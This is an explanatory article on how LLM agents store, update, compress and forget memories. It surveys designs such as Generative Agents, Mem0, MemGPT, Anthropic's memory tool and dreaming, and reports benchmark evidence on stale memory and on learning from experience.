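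Correlation also makes errors harder to repair. In both METR runs with repairs, the agent had a clear error message to work from. When a different agent researched the wrong student, no error message appeared, and the later steps built on the mistake. Asking the model to check its own work may not help in such a case, because whatever caused the mistake can also lead the model to approve the result.

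## How can an agent store and recall its experience?

AutoGPT's vector memory could store entries and search them, but it didn't correct old ones or remove those that no longer mattered. A complete memory system performs five operations, which the Lisbon trip can illustrate:

- **Store:** write information somewhere outside the context window. The agent notes that the traveller is allergic to shellfish.
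- **Retrieve:** find the note and copy it into the window, ideally before booking a restaurant.
- **Update:** change a note when the facts change. She moves the trip from May to June, so the agent changes the dates.
- **Compress:** replace a lot of text with a little. Forty fare searches become one line giving the cheapest flight after nine.
- **Forget:** delete a note, or stop retrieving it. Nobody needs the hotel's door code after the trip.

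Designs differ mainly in whether fixed code or a model makes these decisions. They appear below roughly in that order, and all but the last leave the model's weights unchanged.

### Scoring every memory

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, populated a simulated town with 25 characters, all run by GPT-3.5. The characters cook breakfast, go to work and pass on gossip. Whatever a character perceives, the scaffold records as a sentence in plain English, such as "The refrigerator is empty", along with the time of the event and the time it last retrieved the entry. The list soon becomes too long for the context window. Before each decision, the scaffold therefore gives every entry a score and puts the highest-scoring ones in the prompt:

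$$\text{score} = \alpha_1 \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_2 \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_3 \cdot \text{relevance}$$

Recency is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of hours of game time since the scaffold last retrieved the entry. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the scaffold creates the entry. For example, cleaning a room got a 2 and asking someone out on a date an 8. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the entry and the current situation, which is the dot product of the two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. The scaffold rescales each score so that the lowest value among the entries becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Park and colleagues set all three weights ($\alpha$) to 1.

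Suppose the Lisbon agent used this formula when choosing a flight and had only three memories, last retrieved 72 hours, 1 hour and 24 hours ago. Each cell shows the raw value, then the rescaled one.

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She won't fly before nine | 0.70 → 0 | 8 → 1 | 0.8 → 1 | 2.00 |
| Compared hotel prices near the station | 0.995 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 0.4 → 0.2 | 1.20 |
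| The hotel's website rejected her card | 0.89 → 0.64 | 6 → 0.6 | 0.3 → 0 | 1.24 |

The note about flights comes first although it is the oldest, because it has the highest importance and relevance.

Rescaling can exaggerate small differences in recency. The raw recency value takes about 138 hours to halve, so three days should make only a modest difference, but the flight note loses a full point after rescaling because it is the oldest of the three. Retrieving a memory also resets its recency value, which makes the scaffold more likely to retrieve it again.

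The system compresses memories through what Park and colleagues call reflection. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the scaffold does the following:

1. It shows the model the 100 latest entries and asks for three broad questions that they could answer.
2. It retrieves the memories that bear on each question, including earlier reflections.
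3. It asks the model for five insights, with the numbers of the entries that support each one.
4. It stores the insights as new entries that point back to their evidence.

The original entries stay in the store. One character, a student called Klaus, had to pick an acquaintance to spend an hour with. Using only raw observations, he picked the neighbour he ran into most often, though they only met in passing. With reflection, he picked Maria, who shared his interest in research.

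Park and colleagues tested which parts mattered by interviewing the characters with some or all of their memories switched off. They also had people write answers in character. A hundred participants ranked the answers by how believable they were, and the researchers converted the rankings to ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking video game players. The full version scored 29.9, compared with 26.9 without reflections and 25.6 without reflections or stored plans. The answers people wrote scored 23.0, and the version with no memories scored 21.2. Plain observations made the largest difference, about 4.4 points, followed by reflection with 3.0.

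These ratings measure believability, and a character can give a believable answer that is wrong. The reduced versions also answered from memories that the full version had collected over two days. Park and colleagues think this made the differences between versions smaller.

This design typically fails by retrieving the wrong memories, or only some of the right ones. A character called Tom knew that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at her Valentine's Day party, but wasn't sure there was a party. The scaffold had found his memory of planning the discussion but not his memory of hearing about the party. The model also sometimes filled gaps from its training, as when one character described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*. Because the scaffold never deletes anything, the search gets harder as the store grows.

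### Extracting facts and revising them

A store of facts can stay much smaller than a store of everything that happened. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe a system of this kind, which their company sells. After each exchange between a user and an assistant, the scaffold gives a model the new messages, the ten before them and a summary of the whole conversation. The model returns any facts worth keeping. For each one, the scaffold uses embeddings to find the ten most similar memories in the store, and the model picks one of four operations:

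| In the store | New information | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about food | She is allergic to shellfish | Add |
| She wants two day trips | One of them should be to Sintra | Update |
| She wants a day trip to Évora | She has dropped Évora | Delete |
| She won't fly before nine | She repeats that nine is the earliest | No change |

So a model selects what to store whenever the code triggers a write. Later, the scaffold embeds the user's question and retrieves the stored facts closest to it, as AutoGPT did. Chhikara and colleagues tested Mem0 on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations between two people that average 26,000 tokens each. The stored facts took up about 7,000 tokens per conversation.

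The store lacks anything the model leaves out when it extracts facts, and dates seem easy to lose. Chhikara and colleagues used ChatGPT's memory feature to record the LoCoMo conversations, and most of the memories had no dates, although the prompt asked for them.

Bad edits can do more damage than omissions because they destroy information the system already had. In a LoCoMo example from *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a man named Andrew adopted a dog named Buddy and later mentioned that he had named a new puppy Scout. The model treated the news about Scout as contradicting what it had stored about Buddy. It deleted two memories about Buddy and added one about Scout, so the system could no longer work out how many dogs Andrew had. In another conversation, a woman who loved turtles turned out to be allergic to them, and the model deleted the memory that she found them peaceful.

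One safeguard is to mark old facts as out of date without removing them, as a second version of Mem0 does. It stores facts as a graph, a network of people, places and things connected by labelled relationships. For example, "lives in" might connect "Alice" to "San Francisco". If Alice moves, the scaffold marks that link as invalid, and the agent can still find out where she used to live. To answer a question, the scaffold either follows links from the people and things named in the question or compares the question's embedding with each relationship.

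*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original text and lets a model revise the description attached to it. The idea comes from the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping notes on cards that refer to each other. Each note records what was said and when, and a model adds keywords, tags and a short description. When a new note arrives, the scaffold finds the most similar existing notes, usually ten. The model decides which of them to link to the new note, and may then rewrite their keywords, tags and descriptions.

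Suppose the Lisbon agent has noted that the traveller won't fly before nine, and later learns that she takes her daughter to school at eight. The model could link the two notes and add to the first note's description that her early mornings are busy. The embedding covers both the description and the original text, so a search about early trains would be more likely to find the note about flights.

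But if the model gets the connection wrong, it writes the mistake into older notes as well as the new one. Linked notes might also encourage a model to answer questions it should decline. Two versions of GPT-4o did worse on LoCoMo's unanswerable questions with A-MEM than with the whole conversation in the prompt, though Xu and colleagues' results don't establish why.

### Paging between the window and storage

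In both Mem0 and A-MEM, the scaffold writes to memory on a fixed schedule. The earlier *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) gives the agent itself more control. Its design is based on virtual memory in operating systems. When a computer runs short of fast memory, it moves data to disk and fetches it back when a program needs it, so programs can work as though the computer had more fast memory than it does. MemGPT treats the context window as the fast memory and a database as the disk.

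The window has three parts. The first holds fixed instructions, including how to use the memory. The second holds a small block of notes that the model can edit, such as the user's name and preferences. The third holds recent messages, preceded by a summary of older ones. Outside the window, one store automatically keeps every message, and another holds documents and any text that the model saves.

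As the window fills up, the scaffold takes these steps:

1. At about 70% full, it inserts a warning. The model can then save whatever it will need to its notes or to the outside store.
2. At 100%, the scaffold removes the oldest messages, for example enough to free half the window.
3. It has the model write a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages.

With GPT-4's original window of 8,192 tokens, the warning would come at about 5,700 tokens, and the scaffold would remove about 4,100 tokens once the window was full. The removed messages stay in the database, so the model can still look up details that the summary leaves out.

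The model retrieves stored information by calling a search function, which returns results one page at a time. Before replying to the user, the model can ask the scaffold to run it again immediately so that it can read the next page or search for something else. One result can therefore supply the next query. Packer and colleagues tested this with 140 pairs of random identifiers, where looking up one identifier could return another that the model had to look up in turn. GPT-4 alone failed every time when the task required three or more extra lookups, while GPT-4 with MemGPT managed all four levels of the test.

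MemGPT typically fails by ending its search too soon. When Packer and colleagues had it answer questions using Wikipedia, the right article was often outside the first dozen results, and the model frequently stopped requesting more results before reaching it. The design also depends on a model that calls functions reliably, and GPT-3.5 did much worse than GPT-4 in the same scaffold.

### Files and compaction

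By 2026, Anthropic was offering developers a simpler version of the same idea, in which an agent keeps its long-term memory in ordinary text files. The *Memory tool* documentation lists six commands that Claude can use in a folder called "memories": view a file or folder, create a file, replace text, insert text, delete, and rename. The developer's program carries out each command, so the developer can store the files on any computer or in any database.

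The model decides what to write, when to write it and how to organise it. To find something, it lists the folder and opens the files whose names look relevant, instead of searching by embedding. For the Lisbon trip, it might find a file called "lisbon_bookings" and read that the flight is paid for but the hotel isn't.

Anthropic's servers add an instruction to check the folder before doing anything else and to assume that the context window could be cleared at any moment. AutoGPT's instructions included nearly the same advice in 2023. Since then, the models have changed more than the method. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* reports that the company's latest models save better organised notes and are more selective about what they keep.

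For software projects that take many sessions, the *Memory tool* page recommends that the first session create a progress log, a feature checklist and a reference to the project's startup script. Each later session begins by reading these and ends by updating the log. The agent should tick off a feature only after testing that it works end to end, because a feature ticked off too early would mislead every later session.

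Developers can also have Anthropic host the files. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a hosted memory store appears to the agent as a folder, which it reads and edits with the same tools it uses for other files. Each memory can hold up to 100 kilobytes, or around 17,000 English words. Several agents can share a store, and a developer can let each agent read a company-wide store but write only to its own user's store. Anthropic records who made each change. If an agent saves something wrong, the developer can trace the session it came from and restore an earlier version.

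Files keep information between sessions, but a single long session can still fill the window. He (2026), in *Context engineering*, a guide from Anthropic, describes two ways to make room:

- **Compaction** replaces the whole conversation with a summary, and the agent continues from there. By default, this happens at 150,000 tokens.
- **Tool-result clearing** removes only the old results of actions, such as the text of a web page, and leaves a short placeholder. The model can still see that it opened the page and can open it again. By default, clearing starts at 100,000 tokens and spares the three latest results.

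In He's example, an agent reads eight long reviews of animals used in research on ageing. Each review is about 41,000 tokens, so four are enough to trigger compaction. The text of the reviews is safe to clear because the agent can reread them. The agent's comments and the user's questions exist only in the conversation, so they need a summary. A finding that the next session will build on, such as killifish's lifespan of only four to six months, should go in a file.

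Compaction can lose a detail that seems unimportant at the time. "No flights before nine" might become "prefers convenient flight times", and the agent could later book a flight at 8:40 without breaking any condition it can still see. The risk grows over a long job because each compaction also summarizes the previous summary. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, it has a 59% chance of surviving five. For this reason, Anthropic recommends combining compaction with memory files, which hold information that must survive.

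An agent that keeps its memory in files may give a file a poor name and never open it again, or save a new note without noticing that it contradicts an old one. Anthropic's *Dreams* documentation warns that a memory store gathers duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries over many sessions, because each edit covers only a small part of the store. The *Memory tool* page recommends that developers periodically delete files that no agent has opened for a long time.

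### Reviewing past sessions

Anthropic also addresses cluttered stores with a separate clean-up process called dreaming, which it announced at a developer conference in May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and offers as a research preview. A dream is a job that runs outside the agent's normal work. It reads a memory store and the records of past sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and new conclusions added. The old store stays unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one if needed.

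According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), dreaming can find patterns that no single agent could see, such as a mistake that many agents make or a preference that a whole team shares. Suppose a travel company runs hundreds of agents, and twelve of them each record a single failed card payment. A dream could establish that all twelve were using the same hotel's website and leave one note telling agents to phone that hotel instead.

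Reflection in *Generative Agents* worked similarly, but it drew on one character's memories and only added entries. A dream can combine many agents' experience and rewrite the memory they all will read, so a mistake could spread further. If the twelve payments failed because of an hour-long outage, the agents would keep phoning the hotel unnecessarily. Replacing a contradicted entry with the latest value also assumes that the latest value is correct and that the two really conflict. The entry about Andrew's first dog was lost because the system wrongly assumed a conflict. Developers can choose to review the changes before they take effect, but this adds work.

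There is little public evidence on how well dreaming works. Anthropic's announcement reports that the completion rate of agents at Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, rose about sixfold in Harvey's own tests. This means the agents completed at most about 17% of the tasks before. The announcement doesn't describe the tasks or separate the effect of dreaming from that of having a memory at all.

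### Training a model to manage memory

All the models described so far manage memory by following written instructions. Yan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to manage memory. In this method, a model tries different outputs, and training adjusts its weights to make the successful ones more likely. Their system, Memory-R1, still stores memories as text outside the model, so it can take on a new user without more training.

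Memory-R1 has two models. The memory manager receives a new fact and the related memories and chooses among Mem0's four operations. The answering model receives a question and 60 memories retrieved by a search, picks out the useful ones and answers. Yan and colleagues built both from fairly small open models, with 3 to 14 billion weights.

Deciding what to reward is difficult because nobody has labelled the right operation for thousands of facts. Yan and colleagues therefore apply the manager's operation to the store, then have the answering model, whose weights they hold fixed at this stage, answer a question that depends on the result. The manager gets a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one, and 0 otherwise.

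In the more successful of two training methods, the manager makes several attempts at the same decision. Training then compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with those of the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

For example, the manager might make four attempts to store the news about Scout. One updates the old memory to cover both dogs, which leads to the correct answer, and the other three lead to wrong answers. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The successful attempt gets $A = 1.73$ and the others get −0.58 each, so training makes the update more likely and the alternatives less likely. If all four attempts had led to the correct answer, their rewards would have been equal and the comparison would have provided no training signal.

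Yan and colleagues needed only 152 questions with known answers. After training, the manager correctly combined Buddy and Scout into one memory.

A manager trained this way learns to keep whatever helps answer the training questions. The reward doesn't protect information those questions don't cover, or require the memories to be well written. Yan and colleagues present the allergy conversation as another success because the trained manager kept the fact that the woman likes turtles. But its new entry lists cockroaches among the reptiles she is allergic to, then repeats the allergies in the next sentence. The entry would still get the full reward if the question was whether she could keep a turtle. Their data also consisted entirely of conversations, so the manager had no practice with the login details and half-finished tasks that caused problems for the agents of 2023.

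Researchers have continued to work on trained memory managers, including in *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) and *Uni-Mem* (2026).

### Why larger context windows don't replace memory

The simplest alternative to all these designs is to put the entire history in the prompt. This avoids many of their failures because it doesn't rely on a search that can miss entries or a summary that can drop details. A window of a million tokens would hold 38 LoCoMo conversations of average length.

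Chhikara and colleagues' results support this approach when the history fits in the prompt. With the full conversation in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini answered 72.9% of LoCoMo questions correctly, as judged by another model, compared with 66.9% using Mem0 and 68.4% using Mem0's graph version. The result is more convincing because it comes from the company that sells Mem0.

Mem0's advantage was in speed and cost. For each question, it put about 1,800 tokens of memories in the prompt instead of the full conversation's 26,000. The slowest twentieth of answers took at least 1.4 seconds with Mem0 and at least 17 seconds with the full conversation. However, the token figures leave out building the memory, which takes at least one model call for each of about 300 exchanges. If each exchange used 1,000 tokens, Mem0 would need 300,000 tokens before the first question. It saves about 24,000 per question,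 so it would use fewer tokens overall only from the thirteenth question on. For two or three questions about a long conversation, putting it all in the prompt is probably cheaper as well as more accurate.

An agent that works for weeks at 100,000 tokens a day would fill a million-token window in ten days. Its accuracy may fall well before then. The eight reviews in He's example total 329,000 tokens, only about a third of such a window, but He considers clearing old text worthwhile because models already recall less reliably at that length.

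A full history also keeps outdated facts. If the traveller has changed her dates three times, the transcript contains all four versions, and the model has to work out which one is current every time it reads them. A memory system can work this out once, when she makes the change, but if it gets the dates wrong, later steps will rely on the error. If the system also keeps the transcript, as MemGPT does, the agent can check the dates against it.

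## Does added memory make agents better at their work?

Memory has improved agents' work in several controlled tests, but by less than their recall scores would suggest. An agent with outdated memories can do worse than one with none. Benchmarks often mix three abilities, which the Lisbon trip illustrates. An agent that recalls facts can say that the traveller won't fly before nine. An agent that notices when facts expire stops looking for May flights once she moves the trip to June. An agent that improves with experience plans her next trip, to Porto, better or faster because it has already planned the one to Lisbon.

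### Recalling a fact

LoCoMo, the set of long conversations that Mem0's developers used, and LongMemEval (2024) both mainly test recall. LongMemEval has 500 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant, including some whose answers changed during the chats and some that the chats don't answer. Its successor, LongMemEval-V2 (2026), is designed for agents meant to become like experienced colleagues.

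LoCoMo is now a weak test of memory because its conversations fit easily in a modern context window. GPT-4o-mini did better with the whole conversation in its prompt than with Mem0, so a high score may show only that a memory system lost little of what the model could have read anyway. The agent can also tell from each question what to look for, whereas an agent booking a flight has to remember without being asked that the traveler won't fly before a certain time.

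Agents often fail to use facts they have retrieved. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) counted 55 cases in its hardest episodes where the retrieved text contained the correct, latest value. The agents ignored it in 25 of them (45%). Better retrieval barely changed this. In episodes that involved several facts, even agents with a clean transcript of everything that had happened ignored up to half of them.

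An agent may also store the right memory but fail to give it to the model. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle, but chose six memory entries before seeing each task. When a puzzle came back, the six entries included the right rule only 40 of 154 times. Lorica discusses two pieces of research together, but this result seems to come from Continual-ARC, a benchmark that tests whether agents improve through experience, because it involves recurring puzzles.

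A stored fact helps only if every stage works:

$$P(\text{used}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

An agent that stored everything it needed, but had a retrieval rate of 40/154 and a usage rate of 30/55, would use about a seventh of it (0.26 × 0.55 ≈ 0.14). This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different agents and tasks.

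### Knowing when a fact has expired

Researchers still pay less attention to discarding memories than to collecting them, according to a survey of 435 papers on always-on agents, cited in *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026).

In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when old memories become wrong. In their main experiment, a simulated agent repeatedly chose a tool for a task and remembered what worked. Partway through, the test changed which tool worked, but the tasks looked the same. A second experiment did the same with real data files and program libraries, and a third changed a user's preferences. Each experiment had 50 runs of 160 tasks. The table gives success rates while the old memories were wrong.

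| What changed | Memory that keeps every entry in use | No memory | Memory that withdraws contradicted entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool that works | 21.0% | 30.9% | 95.0% |
| The tool that works, with real files | 20.3% | 29.8% | 95.0% |
| The user's preferences | 13.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% |

In all three, the agent would have done better with its memory erased. That memory had worked well before the change, when its entries were still correct.

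These experiments used fixed code in place of a language model, so that only the memory rules differed. They show that stale memory can be worse than none, but they don't show how often this happens to real agents. The 95% figure mostly measures how quickly the memory system reacted to the change, because the system made nearly all its errors in the first few tasks afterward and then got everything right.

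Zhou and colleagues' system, TEPA, labels each memory with a key that says what it is about. "She travels in May" and "she travels in June" would share the key "month of travel", so the system can tell that they conflict. It counts how often new evidence has supported a memory ($s$) or contradicted it ($f$), and estimates the chance that the memory is still valid:

$$q = \frac{s + 1}{s + f + 2}$$

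TEPA can withdraw a memory when $q$ falls below 0.3. This rule alone would be slow, because a memory with ten pieces of supporting evidence starts at 11/12 and would need 25 contradictions to be withdrawn. TEPA therefore also withdraws a memory when its recent success rate falls below 34%, which can happen after only three outcomes. It archives withdrawn memories in case they become valid again.

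Replacing the old entry with the newest one didn't help in the tool experiments. That version recorded only successes, so it kept the old tool until the agent happened to succeed with another, and it scored 21.0%, the same as the memory that kept everything. In the preferences experiment, even with extra checks on new memories, TEPA's overall success rate of 91.0% was statistically indistinguishable from the rate with no memory.

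Zhou and colleagues also ran a test with an actual language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, on a benchmark where each new fact is stated directly. The model answered 58.3% of questions correctly when every entry stayed in use, and 89.0% with either TEPA or simple replacement. So when a user says plainly that the trip is now in June, overwriting the old date is enough. TEPA scored only 4% on questions that required combining several facts, a problem that tracking expiry doesn't address.

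An agent does worse with memory than without it when ξη > $b$, where ξ is the chance that it retrieves a stale memory, η is the chance that it then follows that memory, and $b$ is the benefit it gets from memories that are still correct. For example, if an agent retrieves a stale memory in half its tasks and follows it 80% of the time, its correct memories have to raise its success rate by more than 40 percentage points for memory to help.

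The value of η varies a lot between models. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) replaced an unrelated fact in the prompt with an outdated one, while keeping the newer fact and stating which came first. Qwen2.5, an open model, answered all 74 questions correctly with the unrelated fact but only 33 with the outdated one. All 41 errors (55% of the questions) repeated the outdated fact. The later Qwen3 made nine such errors (12%).

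The test may exaggerate the problem. In one of its examples, the "new" fact is that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the "outdated" one is that Pierre Beaumarchais did. Beaumarchais did write it, so the model had probably also learned the "outdated" answer in training. An agent that reads about a traveller's new dates won't have learned the old ones that way.

Stale memories also harmed agents that had to act on them. *When Memory Lies* (2026) tested image-processing agents in a simulated environment with deadly squares and gave them outdated memories of where things were. In the main test, GPT-4o succeeded 14.4% of the time and died 74.4% of the time when it trusted these memories, compared with 28.8% and 28.0% without any memory. Filtering out the stale entries before the agent read them raised success by 18 to 24 percentage points, though the filter was given information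 on which entries were stale. In all four models tested, having the agent check each entry first was safer than trusting the memory.

Correcting a fact may not be enough, because the agent may already have drawn conclusions from it. If the traveller moves her trip to June, an agent can change the date and still have a note to "book before the May holiday". *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested this with 462 questions. Agents answered 90.7% correctly when the original fact was corrected but an outdated conclusion remained, and 99.6% when that conclusion was also removed. Replacing the conclusion with an unrelated one of the same form and length gave 99.1%, so the errors came from its content rather than the extra text.

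Cleaning up memory can cause new errors. *StaleBench* (2026) tested ERASE, a method that finds the five stored facts nearest to each new statement and has a model keep, rewrite or delete them. Only 1.3% of answers were outdated, but searches no longer found any version of 13.3% of the facts, because the model had deleted facts about people or things unrelated to the new statement. The agent planning the Lisbon trip might delete the museum's opening times when it is told that the hotel has changed its breakfast hours.

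### Getting better with experience

A strong model may do well at a series of tasks without learning anything from them. To measure learning, researchers compare the agent's performance with that of an identical agent that starts each task with no memory of the others. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference "gain".

The benchmark covers six kinds of work: adapting to a codebase, querying a database, analysing disease studies, monitoring radio signals, forecasting sales and playing poker. In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. The agent can make up to 15 queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. An agent that has learned how the tables work should need fewer queries. Halfway through,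 the test renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

To compare different tasks, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{memory}} - \bar r_{\text{wiped}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{wiped}}}$$

Suppose an agent needs nine queries per question and earns a reward of 0.4 when its memory is wiped, but needs six and earns 0.6 when its memory is kept. If the maximum reward is 1, its normalised gain is (0.6 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 33%.

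The table shows ten of the 12 systems tested. "Whole history" means the agent's past work stays in the prompt for as long as it fits. With a notepad, the model updates a set of notes at each step. ACE updates a list of lessons after each problem. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that compact their history as it grows.

| Model | Memory | Normalised gain | Cost of a run |
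|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole history | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole history | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% | $13.30 |
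| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Whole history | 6.2% | $15.20 |

All 12 systems did better on average with their memory than without it. But the best one achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement, and it had the simplest memory.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history beats dedicated memory systems, but their results show this for Sonnet 4.6 and not for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 did equally well at the same cost, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad was slightly ahead, by less than the margin of error. Their tasks also favour whole histories because each has only tens of problems, while the history of an agent that works for months would outgrow its context window.

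Gain alone can be misleading. Sonnet 4.6 gained 18.2% with the notepad, but its normalised reward, which compares every system with the same fixed baseline, was only 3.5%, compared with 22.3% when it had the whole history. The notepad version seems to have started from a lower level, so it learned a fair amount but still did worse than the version with the whole history.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. With the whole history, Sonnet 4.6 clearly learned to forecast sales and map radio channels. It learned almost nothing about poker, the codebase or the disease studies, where misleading correlations seem to have confused every system. Systems often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

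A gain from memory doesn't show what the agent reused. *AgentCL*, another benchmark, addresses this by giving agents two kinds of task sequence, only one of which is designed so that parts of earlier solutions, evidence or workflows will be useful later. If memory helps just as much in both, the agent is probably not benefiting from the specific things it learned, and may instead have picked up something more general, such as how to format its answers.

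Other benchmarks apply the same idea to longer or more open-ended work. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), agents do office-style work and must pass each level to unlock the next, which current agents struggle to do. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives agents a series of machine learning research projects and measures whether earlier projects change where the agents start, what they try and how well they finish.

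Smaller comparisons have found modest benefits. *ArcMemo* (2025) saved general concepts from solved puzzles instead of the solutions. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, this improved the score by 7.5% relative to the same approach without memory, which would take an agent from 56 puzzles in 100 to about 60. When Anthropic launched its memory tool in 2025, it reported that combining the tool with automatic clearing of old context improved performance on an internal search test by 39%. Clearing alone gave 29%, so adding the memory tool improved performance by about a further 8% (1.39/1.29 ≈ 1.08).

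### What Anthropic found when Claude kept its own notes

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) describes experiments on how Claude writes and uses memories. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 covers them in detail in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026).

Some of the experiments used the database task from Continual Learning Bench. Claude started each question in a new session, with only a memory folder from earlier sessions. After answering, it learned the correct answer and could write a note. Ideally, it would record a mistake, guess the cause, test the guess and turn the result into a rule.

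Newer models completed more of these steps. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses. Opus 4.7 combined its notes in one document and marked which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole process, and most of its entries contained a rule and the evidence for it. The later Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 scored about the same as Opus 5 with memory and slightly higher without it, so memory improved their scores a little less.

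Detailed instructions helped the older model and could hurt newer ones. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes less than half the time before answering. Its score rose from 0.364 to 0.641 when the researchers told it to read them first and to test its guesses, according to Lorica. Sonnet 5 read its notes nine times out of ten without a reminder. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 improved markedly when told only that they had a memory folder, but lost most of that benefit when told to record only failures. That loss makes sense for the database task, where a query that worked is often the most useful thing to write down.

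The experiment that attracted most attention used the video game Pokémon Red, in which a player explores a map and earns badges. The researchers compared the memory folders of two models after about 10,000 steps:

| | Sonnet 3.7 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory files | 413 | 10 |
| Folders | 225 | 2 |
| Badges | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, made a file for every battle, item and character it encountered. These files kept going out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more time on them. At around step 10,000, it began its fourth "master" folder. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine and didn't move in the game.

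Fable 5 recorded plans, routes and rules it had worked out. It didn't record its money or its position, because the game shows them on screen. One top-level file held its current goals and its own rules for using the memory, and the other nine held details.

This comparison doesn't show that fewer notes caused the better result. Fable 5 is a much more capable model and might have won more badges than Sonnet 3.7 even without notes. Separating the two effects would have required running Fable 5 without its folder or with Sonnet 3.7's. The 17 wasted steps are better evidence because they show directly how an agent can keep notes instead of doing the work.

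Fable 5's rules weren't necessarily sound either. After failing seven times to catch an easy Pokémon, it changed the timing of its button presses, caught it on the next try, and wrote down the new timing as a rule to use after three failures. Catching Pokémon depends partly on chance, so one success is weak evidence that the new timing helped.

A wrong note can affect many later steps. In another run, Claude recorded that a building was on the east side of a mountain when it was on the west. It concluded that it had already crossed the mountain and marked that part as done. It then fell down the same one-way slope three times and never reached the next city. The researchers ran the dreaming process on a copy of the notes. The process compared the notes with the record of the session and corrected the location, after which Claude crossed the mountain and reached the city. This is only one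 example, and the record contained the right answer.

Dreaming can also reorganise what an agent knows into a wiki, a set of linked pages on different topics. Anthropic tested this on about 350,000 files from Stainless, a software company it had bought. Agents running Opus 5 built the wiki over 128 sessions, and the researchers then asked 25 questions about the files.

| What Claude could use | Share of marking criteria met |
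|---|---|
| The wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| The wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original files | 53% |
| Search and the wiki | up to 61% |

Even the finished wiki was slightly worse than plain search, but the two worked better together and used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. Whether this saves tokens overall depends on how many it took to build the wiki. If each of the 128 sessions used 500,000 tokens, for example, the wiki would have to be used for 3,200 questions to make up for them.

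The wiki helped more when the answers were spread across several documents. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required several files, Claude scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone. The wiki brought no clear gain on a task where most answers were in a single file. In another case, Claude turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a 68-page wiki of 203 kilobytes, 1.77 times the size of the originals, without summarising them.

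Several agents writing to the same memory can destroy each other's work. In a simulated company purchase, agents recorded the terms of a set of contracts in one shared table in a wiki and overwrote each other's entries. The briefing that Claude wrote from the wiki covered 41 of the 57 facts it should have. Claude then reviewed the failure and rewrote the instructions for building the wiki. Under the new instructions, a single agent wrote a page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word. Lorica reports that the next briefing covered all 57 facts.

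The new instructions assigned each page one author and also required exact quotes, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed. Claude had also revised the instructions after failing at this same task, so a new set of contracts would be a better test of whether the instructions work in general.

### How to run a fair test

Suppose a company wants to know whether memory makes its travel agent better. A fair test would look like this:

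1. **Change only the memory.** Both versions use the same model, tools, instructions and limit on steps.
2. **Give both versions the same trips in the same order.** One keeps its memory throughout, and the other starts each trip with an empty store. Some trips should have something in common, such as the traveller or the city, and others shouldn't.
3. **Add two more versions for comparison.** One has the whole history in its prompt, which shows whether a memory system is needed at all. The other has irrelevant notes of the same length, which shows whether the content of the notes matters.
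4. **Change some facts partway through.** Count the results before and after the change separately, because a good average can hide a period when memory did harm.
5. **Count finished trips that meet every condition.** Recall scores are useful for explaining failures, but they can't replace this count.

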